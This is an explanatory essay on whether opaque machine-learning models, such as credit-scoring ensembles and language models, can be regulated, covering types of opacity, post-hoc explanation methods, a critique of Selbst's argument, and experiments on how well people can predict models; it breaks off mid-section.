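# Can Opaque AI Models Be Regulated? Predicting Their Outputs and Finding the Normative Questions

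## What makes a model opaque, and what a regulator might want explained

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a rule that a computer learned from data, not one that a programmer wrote. Banks use such models to decide who gets a loan, and insurers use them to price policies. The large language models behind chatbots, which produce text in reply to text, are also machine-learning models. A model is opaque when an observer does not understand how it works, whatever the reason. Opacity can make it harder to enforce rules on the model's owner. For example, if a bank must not discriminate, or must keep enough capital against its loans, an official has to check what the bank's model does but may be unable to understand it.

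People usually discuss model opacity using terms like "transparency" or "the black box", which cover several different problems. In the law-review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate these problems and argue that they need different remedies.

### How a computer learns a model

A bank that wants to predict who will repay starts with examples, such as the records of 100,000 past loans. Each record contains features, which are the facts the model may use, such as income, debts, time at the present address and missed payments. Each record also contains an outcome. The bank has to choose which outcome to predict, because no database directly records whether someone is "creditworthy". It might use "missed three payments in a row within two years" as a measurable stand-in, called the target variable. The bank could instead train a model to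 predict its profit on each customer. The two models would rank people differently, since a customer who pays late and runs up fees can be more profitable than one who pays on time.

Next comes the training objective, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions miss the recorded outcomes. In the commonest methods the computer begins with arbitrary settings, compares predictions with outcomes, nudges the settings in whichever direction lowers the number, and repeats this until the number stops falling. The settings are the model's parameters. In the simplest case there is one weight for each feature plus a constant, and the score is a sum:

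score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the applicant's features, the w's are the learned weights and b is the constant. A deep neural network chains many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step between layers. Developers can also add a penalty for complexity to the objective. This technique, called regularization, produces a simpler model that is slightly less accurate on the old loans.

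The finished model returns a score, such as a 7% chance of default. Someone at the bank sets the threshold that turns the score into a decision. If the threshold is 6%, the bank refuses the loan. So people choose the examples, features, target variable, objective and threshold, and the computer calculates only the weights.

For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the target variable is the next token, a word or a piece of one. The objective favours settings that give a high probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then usually train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers. When the model writes, software picks each token at random from the likely candidates. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, notes that the same question can therefore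 produce different answers. Language models are also larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, already had 175 billion parameters.

### Four obstacles to understanding

Selbst and Barocas adapted their list of obstacles from Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of the meanings of "opacity". The first obstacle is secrecy. An applicant may not know that a model scored her, or may know but be unable to see how. Firms withhold this information to protect trade secrets, or because they fear that people will game a scoring rule once they know it. Disclosure solves this problem, and a court can order it if a firm refuses, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman observes in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*. The problem isn't specific to computers, since applicants would have the same complaint about a bank manager who kept his rulebook private.

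Lack of expertise is an equally old source of opacity. Even when a firm hands over its source code, a reader without training may not understand it. A regulator can solve this by hiring an expert, as one would to review a tax return or the drawings of a bridge.

Even after a firm has disclosed everything, experts may find that a model's rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent" that nobody can follow them. Selbst and Barocas call this inscrutability. More disclosure can't help, but a description of the rules that people can understand would. This could come from building a simpler model or finding an accurate summary of the complicated one.

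A rule can also be clear and still make no sense. The law professor Paul Ohm imagined marketers who choose which shoes to advertise to a person based on the fruit she eats at breakfast. Anyone can read that rule, but nobody can explain the connection. Selbst and Barocas deliberately call such a rule "nonintuitive" rather than "counterintuitive", because people have no expectation for it to contradict. Stating the rule more clearly would not help, since the reader needs to know why the rule is what it is. Selbst and Barocas look for that explanation in how people developed the model. Alternatively, developers can restrict the model to features with a familiar link to the outcome, but they then lose any accuracy the strange features would have added.

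Inscrutability and nonintuitiveness can occur separately. The shoe rule is nonintuitive but only one line long, while a model with 500 sensible features about payment history could be too complex for anyone to understand.

Selbst and Barocas hold that these two properties, complexity and strangeness, are what set machine learning apart. That claim is a little too strong, since bureaucracies wrote convoluted rules long before machine learning, and Selbst and Barocas's best example of a baffling credit score comes from the early years of US credit regulation, around 1980 or before. Machine learning seems to differ in the source and degree of these properties. Firms want it because it picks up relationships that people overlook, so complexity and strangeness tend to come with that benefit. Secrecy depends on who holds the model, and lack of training on who is reading it. For systems that are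 opaque by nature, Chesterman sees only hard options: new kinds of explanation, acceptance that some decisions have none, or a refusal to let machines make them.

### What makes a model hard to follow

"Complex" is a vague word, and Selbst and Barocas tie it to four mathematical properties.

Nonlinearity is one thing that makes a model opaque. In a linear model, each step in an input changes the output by the same amount, so if an extra £1,000 of income adds two points at one salary, it adds two points at every salary. Without that regularity, extrapolating is difficult even when the rule is short. In a folktale the authors cite, a single grain of rice doubles each day, reaching 16 grains on the fifth day and more than 500 million on the thirtieth.

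A relationship is monotonic if the output moves in only one direction as the input rises. The legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a real lender whose scoring scale was not monotonic. An applicant got 39 points if she had lived at her present address for less than six months, 30 points for six months to about a year and a half, and 27 points for about a year and a half to about three and a half years. She could not get back to 39 points until she had lived there for seven and a half years.

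The same scale is discontinuous, so a tiny change in an input can make the output jump. An applicant loses nine points on the day she completes her sixth month at an address.

Dimensionality is the number of features a model uses. People can plot only two or three features on a graph. Adding features quickly makes a model harder to understand because features can interact. Five features form 10 pairs and 500 form 124,750, not counting groups of three or more.

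All four properties make it harder to run a model in one's head. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton uses the term simulatability for the degree to which a person can work out a model's output for a given input. Simulatability can be partial, as when a loan officer knows how the score changes with income if everything else stays the same. Selbst and Barocas concede that this is a "remarkably flat and functional" idea of understanding, since a person might simulate a model flawlessly without knowing why it works. They treat it as a minimum.

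Developers can limit the four properties, so an inscrutable credit score is partly a choice. Many lenders use few features and force each one to be monotonic, and Selbst and Barocas suspect that US credit law is the reason. Language models are a harder case, partly because a neural network can construct features that correspond to no human concept. Selbst called this problem "semantics" in *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, a 2017 talk that preceded the article, and listed it beside extreme complexity as a source of inscrutability. The 2018 article sets the problem aside, which is reasonable enough for credit, where experts usually pick features such as length of employment by hand, but it can't be ignored for language models.

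### The what, the how and the why

"Explanation" is also an ambiguous word. In *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, Selbst gave the example of a glass that shattered. One could say that someone dropped it, that the floor is hard, or that glass is brittle. The right answer depends on who is asking, since a person sweeping up the shards wants a different explanation from a chemistry class. Selbst sorted the possible explanations of automated decisions into three layers.

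Suppose a lender with Taylor's scale refuses a woman who has lived at her address for two years. The what layer covers only the inputs, the result and the dominant factors in her case. Her total fell short of the cut-off, and her two years earned 27 points where a newcomer would have earned 39. But Taylor also imagined an applicant who misses by a single point on a scale with eight features. One more point on any feature would have got her the loan, so each is as much "the reason" as the others.

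The "how" layer is the lender's general method for making decisions, which is to assign points to every feature, add them up and apply a cut-off to the total. An explanation of this layer can be full or partial, and can give the rules themselves or only describe how outputs vary with inputs.

The why layer concerns the reasons for making decisions in that way. It includes questions such as why two months at an address should count for more than two years, whether the lender had enough past borrowers of each kind to know, and whether it set out to predict default or profit. The answers lie in the assumptions, the data and the choice of target variable, not in the table of points, so an explanation at this layer, in Selbst's words, "must be external". Selbst uses this division to argue that a regulator who cannot follow the how layer also loses their grasp of the other two.

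### Explanations produced after training

Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." For complicated models, researchers resort to post-hoc explanations, which are simplified accounts of a model's behaviour. A separate method, or the model itself, produces them after training. Such an explanation is faithful if it matches what the model does.

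Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the responsibility for one output. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small weighted sum that approximates the model near that input. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, divides the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be revealed. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the model adds two points per £1,000 of income, an income of £30,000 against an average of £36,000 contributes minus 12 points.

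A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs, ideally a small one, that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a bank refused a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. A language model's own account of its answer is the text it generates when a user asks for its reasons, or the reasoning it writes before answering. The model generates this account token by token, like everything else it writes, so fluency is not evidence that the account is faithful to how the model produced the answer.

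These methods can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of unseen test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which belong to message headers and have nothing to do with religion. But Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that only a complete description of a model is completely faithful to it, and that a good fit around one case does not guarantee a good fit around others. The methods also don't address the why layer. The refused applicant can learn from an attribution that her address lowered her score by 12 points, but not whether an address ought to count.

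### What regulators do with explanations

An ombudsman settling a complaint about one refused loan mostly needs the "what" layer. Wachter and colleagues list three things a refused applicant might want: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change next time. A counterfactual can help with all three. If the bank's letter gives the applicant's income as £30,000 when it is £50,000, that error nearly settles the complaint.

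An agency that investigates discrimination learns little from an explanation of a single decision. As Selbst and Barocas note, a rejected applicant sees her own result but doesn't know how often the lender turns down people like her. Investigators have to compare many decisions. If they find a gap between groups, they also need the why layer, because the legal dispute then tends to depend on whether the lender had a legitimate business reason and whether a less harmful alternative would have worked as well.

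Supervisors monitor firms continuously, and much of this work consists of reviewing the firms' own checks. For example, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators to replace guidance from 2011, describes sound practice as documenting the key modelling choices, assumptions and data, comparing a model's outputs with what later happened, and watching for deterioration. Where a model's theory is hard to evaluate, the regulators suggest that interpretability measures or a comparison with other models may be more practical. They left out generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on how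 to examine credit scoring models.

Officials have the hardest task when they must approve a model in advance. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needs its supervisor's permission before it can use its own models to calculate the capital it must hold. The committee behind those rules warned in 2001 that a "black box" which the bank's staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that supervisors who ask whether a model is explainable will often have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". When supervisors decide whether to approve a model, they may have little or no record of it in use, so they have to judge how it will behave on future applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find that this judgement remains difficult for language models even when the developer has published every weight.

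## The argument that an unreadable mechanism defeats regulation

A supervisor may have every number inside a model and still not know whether to approve it. In *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, Selbst traced this difficulty to the how layer, and one of his slides puts that layer "in the driver's seat". Another slide has a broader slogan in quotation marks: "We cannot effectively regulate what we do not understand".

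### The argument in steps

The slides give the reasoning in fragments. In full sentences it goes like this:

1. Anyone who knows how a model makes decisions knows what each decision will be.
2. Anyone who understands how a model makes decisions knows what to ask about why it makes them that way.
3. People cannot reason about how an inscrutable model makes decisions, even if its owner has disclosed everything.
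4. So people can neither predict an inscrutable model's decisions nor tell what they need from the why layer.

As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Premises 1 and 2 describe what a person gains by understanding the mechanism, but they leave open whether she could gain the same things in some other way. Anyone with a timetable knows when the train leaves, and a passenger without one can ask the guard. To reach line 4, the argument needs another premise:

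5. Reading the mechanism is the only way to predict the decisions and the only way to find the questions.

A further premise connects all this to regulation:

6. Effective regulation requires both the predictions and the questions.

Selbst stated neither of these, and he would probably have rejected premise 5 without some qualification. His closing slide suggests that regulators could ask about the why layer directly, for example by asking a lender whether it was trying to measure creditworthiness or maximise profit. It also mentions regulations that "just fix the problem", perhaps borrowed from environmental law. Regulators could do either without reading the model.

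Premise 6 is also too strong when applied to some officials. An ombudsman deals with a loan that the bank has already refused, so she has nothing to predict, unlike a supervisor who must approve a model in advance.

### A scorecard and 500 trees

An invented example shows what the argument gets right. A lender scores applicants with this rule and approves anyone who reaches 150:

score = 40 × (income ÷ 10,000) − 60 × (missed payments) + (months at current address)

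An applicant has an income of 50,000, one missed payment and 24 months at her address. Her score is 200 − 60 + 24 = 164, and the lender approves the loan. With a second missed payment she would score 104, and the lender would refuse it. Anyone who can do the sum can predict both results. They can also work out that, if refused, she would be 46 points short and would need another 11,500 of income or nearly four more years at the same address.

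The card also prompts questions, such as why length of residence counts at all. Five years at the same address offsets one missed payment. A reader might doubt that this is sensible, or wonder about people who move often for work or have just arrived in the country. The card makes these questions easy to think of, though it doesn't answer them. It is less helpful with others. For example, it doesn't show whether the lender set out to predict default or profit, so a reader would have to know already that lenders make this choice.

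Now suppose the lender replaces the card with 500 decision trees that a computer has learned from past loans, using 40 features from each applicant's file. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income is above 32,400, in which each answer determines the next test. In a tree of depth 6, an applicant goes through up to six tests and reaches one of up to 64 results, each worth some number of points. The model adds up the applicant's points from all 500 trees. Each tree contains up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 tests, so the model contains up to 31,500.

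Because the lender discloses everything, an official could still calculate one applicant's score by hand. She would have to carry out up to 3,000 tests, which at five seconds each would take a little over four hours, and then add 500 numbers. Premise 1 is therefore true of the trees only in the sense that the official can find out what one decision will be. She would learn almost nothing from this about the next applicant. On the card, a missed payment lowered everyone's score by 60 points. In the trees, its effect depends on the other tests along the same paths. It might lower one applicant's score by 80 points and another's by only 5, so there may be no short, true statement of what missed payments do.

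The official can still ask some of the questions that the argument suggests she loses. She has the list of 40 features, and if length of residence is on it, she can ask why. But she can't see how the features work together. Suppose the trees deduct points from people who stayed with one employer, had several months of low income and then returned on reduced pay. Many of those people will have taken parental leave. A scorecard would need a separate line for this rule, and most readers would notice it, but in the trees it could be spread across hundreds of tests of income and length of employment, each of which looks harmless.

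Premise 3 seems right about a model like this one. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) adds that people may be unable to tell which parts of a learned program came from human choices and which came from the training data. In the invented case, nobody at the lender decided to penalise parental leave.

The example favors premise 1, because a three-line card is about as readable as a model can be. Experiments have to test how well people can predict real models by reading them. Most of the dispute over the argument has been about premises 5 and 6.

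### Asking the people who built the model

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) denies in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that any system is wholly inscrutable. He calls the idea a category error because it treats a fact about people as a fact about machinery. People build a system for some purpose and decide that it is good enough for that purpose before they use it. They must have reasons for that decision, and outsiders can examine them. When outsiders can't examine the reasons, Kroll blames the balance of power between the people who control the system and the people it affects.

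He describes two ways to understand a system without following its mechanism. He takes their names from logic, where one can define a collection by a rule for membership or by a list of its members. "Intensional" understanding comes from the design, including what the makers wanted, how they tried to achieve it, and why they chose that approach. A regulator would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the makers rejected, and whether a harmful result would have occurred under all the alternatives or only some. "Extensional" understanding comes from measuring the system's inputs, outputs and effects.

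Kroll's example of online advertising shows why this is plausible. A company may be unable to explain why one person saw one advertisement on one occasion, but it still spends heavily on the system because it can measure clicks and profits. Similarly, the lender with 500 trees presumably had some evidence that the trees worked before it used them to lend money. A regulator can demand that evidence. If the lender has none, Kroll would call its conduct malpractice and would not accept the model's complexity as an excuse.

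Kroll can therefore accept most of premise 3, since he agrees that machine-learning systems are generally hard to understand "at a mechanistic level". He disputes premise 5 by offering other ways to predict a system's outputs and find the normative questions.

He also regards complexity as a choice, and a more recent paper supports him. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that decision-makers control how opaque a system is when they choose an algorithm, and that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones. A firm using a model that nobody can explain can still often disclose something useful, such as the system's objectives or training data. This is a strong reply to lenders who say their credit models are too complex to explain. The reply is weaker for large language models, because developers have no readable model that can do the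 same tasks.

Kroll's case is weakest where a model has learned something that its makers never thought about. He writes that designers consider the behaviours of any human artefact while they design and build it. That may be true of a bridge or a scorecard, but the lender in the example could hand over the minutes of every meeting and none would mention the penalty for parental leave. Kroll expects careful validation to catch bad rules. He imagines a credit model that has learned to favour well-dressed borrowers, and says that reviewers should reject it because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy. Reviewers could find clothing on the list of features, but the list wouldn't show a rule that combines innocent features. A reviewer who measured outcomes would find the leave penalty only if she thought to compare people returning from leave with everyone else. Kroll's methods work well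 for questions that someone already has in mind, but it is much less clear that they can replace reading the model as a source of new questions.

Language models raise a further difficulty for Kroll's test of whether a system is fit for its purpose, because a developer may sell the same model for drafting letters, writing software and answering medical questions. Evidence that it does one of these jobs well is poor evidence that it does the others well, so somebody has to establish its fitness separately for each use.

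Kroll concedes that although information about the design almost always exists, the people who need to review it generally can't get it. He also concedes that an audit can never be guaranteed to uncover the whole mechanism, and that authorities sometimes fail to act on the data they have. The design records also come from the firm under review, and *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) finds that current rules for high-stakes models do not meaningfully address the cherry-picking of models.

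### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Drug regulators already do what premise 6 seems to rule out. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and how it works is still uncertain. Regulators can approve such drugs because trials show that patients who take them do better than patients who don't.

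Relying on a convincing mechanism can even cause harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because this group had more lung cancer and more deaths than the control group. Drug developers usually have some theory of why a drug should work, but roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

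These cases also count against premise 5, since regulators can use a trial to predict results without knowing the mechanism, though only for groups. A trial may show that a drug helps 60 patients in 100, but not whether it will help the next one. Drug regulators manage without the knowledge of each decision described in premise 1, and some financial regulators could too. A supervisor checking whether a bank holds enough capital needs to know what share of borrowers will default, but not which ones.

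The comparison with drugs is weaker in other respects. Researchers in a drug trial can follow the patients who did not get the drug, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, while a lender can retrain its decision trees every quarter, which in effect creates a new product each time.

A bigger difference between drugs and AI models is what regulators need to check. If a drug keeps people alive and its side effects are tolerable, regulators have most of what they need. A lending model can predict repayment very well and still be unacceptable, for instance because it relies on the applicant's sex. A trial could show that the model predicts well, but not whether society should allow the basis for its predictions. The success of drug regulation therefore shows that officials can check safety and performance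 without a readable mechanism, but it is little help with the normative questions in premise 2.

Even within medicine, people disagree about opaque AI systems. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) responds to the charge that putting interpretability ahead of accuracy is a "lethal prejudice", since patients may die from the errors. It defends interpretable systems partly because clinicians may prefer them to more accurate black boxes, and an accurate system can't help patients if clinicians won't use it. *Data over dialogue* (2025) makes the same charge against the preference for opaque systems, which make it harder for clinicians to check a result against their own knowledge. It also suggests that people have exaggerated the accuracy advantage of opaque systems.

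Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. The case is stronger against an automated lender than against a hospital, because a doctor can overrule a strange recommendation, whereas a lender may send out a refusal without anyone looking at it.

### Human deciders are opaque too

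The law regulates loan officers, judges and doctors even though nobody can read their brains. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics of opaque models are applying a double standard. People can give reasons for their decisions, but those reasons are often after-the-fact rationalisations. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant, so a well-groomed young person does better than a dishevelled one. They also cite a review of legal psychology which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. A judge may decide which outcome is fair and then look for precedents to support it, and appeal courts can review her discretion only within narrow limits.

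The double standard may feel natural partly because people wrongly believe that they understand how humans decide. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think this belief leads people to object to opaque algorithms, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

Zerilli and colleagues propose to explain human and machine decisions at the same level. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs and desires rather than by the underlying machinery. For example, we can say that Mary stayed in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. For a model, the equivalent would be something like a feature attribution or a counterfactual. In one of their examples, an insurer tells a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had done 10% or less of her driving at night.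 They would set the standard of transparency by what is at stake in a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. They accept that a stricter standard for machines would probably be justified if machines became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that the intentional stance sometimes fails for models. Dennett allowed explanations in terms of beliefs and desires only where they let people predict behaviour reliably. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a neural network that detects dogs in pictures from 1,200 input features. One intermediate quantity it computes is x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to that quantity. A report that the network would have found a dog if pixel 2 had been blue might be true of one picture but useless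 for the next.

This reply rests on a real difference between people and models. If a loan officer says she distrusts applicants who change jobs often, a colleague can guess fairly well how she will treat a new case without knowing the mechanism behind her decisions, because they share a psychology and a language. Being told that the 500-tree model "cares about missed payments" does not help anyone predict its decisions in this way. Shared psychology can mislead, as the evidence from Zerilli and colleagues shows, but it is a better guide than anyone has to an unfamiliar model.

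Günther and Kasirzadeh also use a real disaster as an example. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after one faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle and the stability software pushed the nose down. Investigators needed to know that the designers had let the system depend heavily on a single sensor, and saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing leaves that out.

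The case supports a weaker conclusion than Günther and Kasirzadeh want. It shows that explanations in terms of beliefs can be inadequate, but the flaw was an engineering choice that an expert could understand and state in a sentence. With an inscrutable model, an expert may have full details of its workings and still not understand it any better. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that observers can still explain such models "on the design level". If that means the weights and the arithmetic, the official is left with the 3,000 tests again. If it means the engineers' choices, the crash instead supports Kroll. He makes a similar point using aircraft, whose designers may require several actuators for one control surface so that the others still work if one fails.

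Günther and Kasirzadeh's argument from responsibility is better. People can redesign an algorithm but not a loan officer's brain, so they bear more responsibility for what the algorithm does and should demand more openness about it. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat this as a default that other considerations can override, such as the loss of a powerful but opaque model. They also mention that humans may have a right to privacy that machines lack.

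The philosopher Scott Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He accepts for the sake of argument that models are as transparent as people, but says that the two are opaque in different ways. The hidden processes in human brains evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone, while models change quickly and developers train them on different data for different goals. Hill argues that human racism is at least predictable, whereas a model may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. An official who has investigated loan officers for twenty years knows which prejudices to look for, but she has no comparable experience with a model that the lender trained last month. Hill doesn't measure how often models discriminate in new ways, so his argument justifies caution more than any particular standard. But officials can test a model by submitting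 the same application twice with one fact changed, which rarely works with a person who remembers the first one.

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision being made, not on whether AI makes it. Refusing a loan requires an explanation even if a person does it, while many uses of AI require none. He adds that an explanation helps only if its reader already knows which considerations are acceptable. In that case, programmers could write those considerations into ordinary software, and nobody would need machine learning. Robbins concludes that nobody should use machine learning to make decisions that require an explanation.

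The second half of the dilemma is unconvincing. A legislature can forbid lenders to consider race or sex without knowing which other facts predict repayment, or how strongly. Lenders want machine learning to find those predictors. People can also recognise an unacceptable consideration that nobody listed in advance. Most readers would object to the penalty for parental leave as soon as they saw it, and this is the kind of discovery premise 2 describes.

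### What the 2018 article changed

In his talk, Selbst already accepted that techniques for making models interpretable don't explain the why layer and can't settle disagreements about what counts as discrimination. He valued them because they let people raise those questions. He still saw the unreadable mechanism as the main obstacle, and thought a regulator could begin to explore the why layer once she had got past it.

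A year later, Selbst and Barocas gave readability a smaller role. They write that explanations of technical systems are "necessary but not sufficient" for the aims of law and policy, and they distinguish three reasons for wanting them. One is respect for the person, who should not face a faceless bureaucracy like the one in Kafka's *The Trial*. Another is practical, since an applicant who knows the rules can try to get a better result next time. Neither reason involves challenging the rules themselves. They complain that the practical approach shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected.

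The remaining reason to want an explanation is that it lets people judge whether the basis of a decision is acceptable. The law professor Pauline Kim had made a point close to premise 2, writing that when a model is not interpretable "it is not even possible to have the conversation". Selbst and Barocas argue that once the conversation starts, people compare the model's rules with their intuitions, which works when a rule is obviously sound or obviously wrong but fails when it is merely strange. They therefore want evidence about how the developers built the model and which options they rejected.

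Selbst and Barocas are therefore close to Kroll, with one clear disagreement. They say that explaining the model is necessary, while Kroll says that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to understand a system in its context. The example of medicines suggests that Kroll is right about checks on overall performance, but Selbst and Barocas have the better case where somebody wants to challenge the rule itself. They note that even Wachter and colleagues, who champion counterfactual explanations, concede that a person contesting a decision will probably need to understand the logic behind it. An applicant who learns only that another 11,500 of income would have got her the loan cannot object to a penalty for parental leave.

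If an official finds that penalty, she still has to decide whether to allow it, and reading more of the trees will not help her decide. People who return on reduced pay may well default more often, in which case the model is accurate. She has to ask whether the lender may use that fact against them, and whether it could have chosen a model that predicts almost as well without penalizing them.

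## Whether people can predict a model by reading it or its explanations

According to Premise 1 of Selbst's argument, anyone who knows how a model makes decisions knows what each decision will be. The three-line scorecard, which made this look obvious, and the 500 trees were both invented examples. Since about 2018, researchers have tested the idea by showing people a model, or an explanation of one, and asking them what the model will do.

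### Two ways to test a reader

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable only if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is so limited that people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. A model with 175 billion parameters would fail the test anywhere in that range.

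Lipton also points out that a model can be large overall but take little work to follow for a single case. For example, someone could easily work out one applicant's result from one of the lender's trees without understanding the whole. He holds that no type of model is simulatable by nature, since a weighted sum with thousands of features may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

A person can work out a completely simulatable model's output for any input, but many officials need only partial simulatability. For example, a supervisor may need to know only that another missed payment never raises anyone's score.

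Researchers use two tests, both from a 2017 paper by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. A supervisor who must approve a model in advance has to do something like this. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input with its output and predicts what the output would be after a stated change to the input, as a refused applicant does when she wonders whether paying off a credit card would have helped.

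A good score on either test doesn't prove that someone understands the model. Selbst and Barocas open their article with a 1967 remark by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that there is "no absolutely reliable test of understanding". If a loan model is right 95% of the time, someone who knows a lot about loans can predict its outputs well by working out the right answers and ignoring the model. The better experiments try to stop people from scoring well this way.

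### Reading small models

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. It used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. The two-feature model was:

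price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those who had a model then guessed what it would predict for new ones. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model came closest, while those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model did worse than even the people who saw no weights. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, had the same results.

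The eight-feature model is still only a weighted sum, so anyone with a calculator could reproduce its predictions exactly. But participants earned $2.50 for the whole task and answered by moving a slider, so probably few did the arithmetic. The result shows how little a casual reader takes in from nine numbers, and we can't infer from it what a bank examiner could do in an afternoon. One weight may also have confused participants, because the model subtracted money for each additional room to offset what it had added for bedrooms and bathrooms.

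Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether people noticed the model's mistakes. They made up an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the two-feature model priced at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. This was far too high because the model did not account for how unusual it is for a one-bedroom apartment to have three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, even though the weights showed that each bathroom added $350,000.

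This happened in three of the four experiments, but not in the third, where participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference disappeared among participants who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. The researchers suspect that the weights gave people too much to look at, so they missed how unusual the apartment was.

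These experiments are evidence against expecting a loan officer to catch a model's errors just because she can see its workings on her screen. They are weaker evidence about regulators, because an examiner's job is more like the researchers' than the participants'. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say they designed the strange apartment by reading the model, whose large weight on bathrooms let them predict where it would go wrong. Seeing the same weight didn't help the participants, who were busy pricing apartments rather than looking for faults.

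Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 online participants worksheets that led them through each model's calculations. They analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that a formula converts into a probability) and a neural network with a single hidden layer of three units. The features had names like "a" and "b", so background knowledge didn't help. After working out a yes-or-no output, participants saw a slightly different input and had to give the new output. They could look at their earlier calculations but had no blank worksheet for redoing them. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

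| Model | Right on the first input | Right after the change | Right on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Four in ten people got the tiny network's output wrong even with instructions for every step, and some needed more than half an hour. After the change, their answers were no better than chance.

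Slack and colleagues also counted the operations that each calculation required. People took longer as the count rose. Their accuracy clearly fell for decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because those models' counts varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations. Only neural networks were that large, however, so the cause may be the type of model rather than its size. Slack and colleagues also cite six experiments by Isaac Lage and colleagues, with 900 participants, in which more complicated sets of rules slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. Under Slack and colleagues' counting method, scoring one applicant on the 500 trees would take about 10,000 operations, far more than any task in either set of experiments.

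The second column of the table is more useful to regulators than the first. Many of the errors in the first column must be slips in arithmetic, and an official who has the model can run it on a computer. The second column shows whether working through one case taught people anything about a similar one. With a decision tree it apparently did, because people can see which test the change affects. With a network of only three units, the experiment detected no such learning.

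### Explanations of larger models

If people can't follow a model, a post-hoc explanation might still help them predict it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to estimate whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

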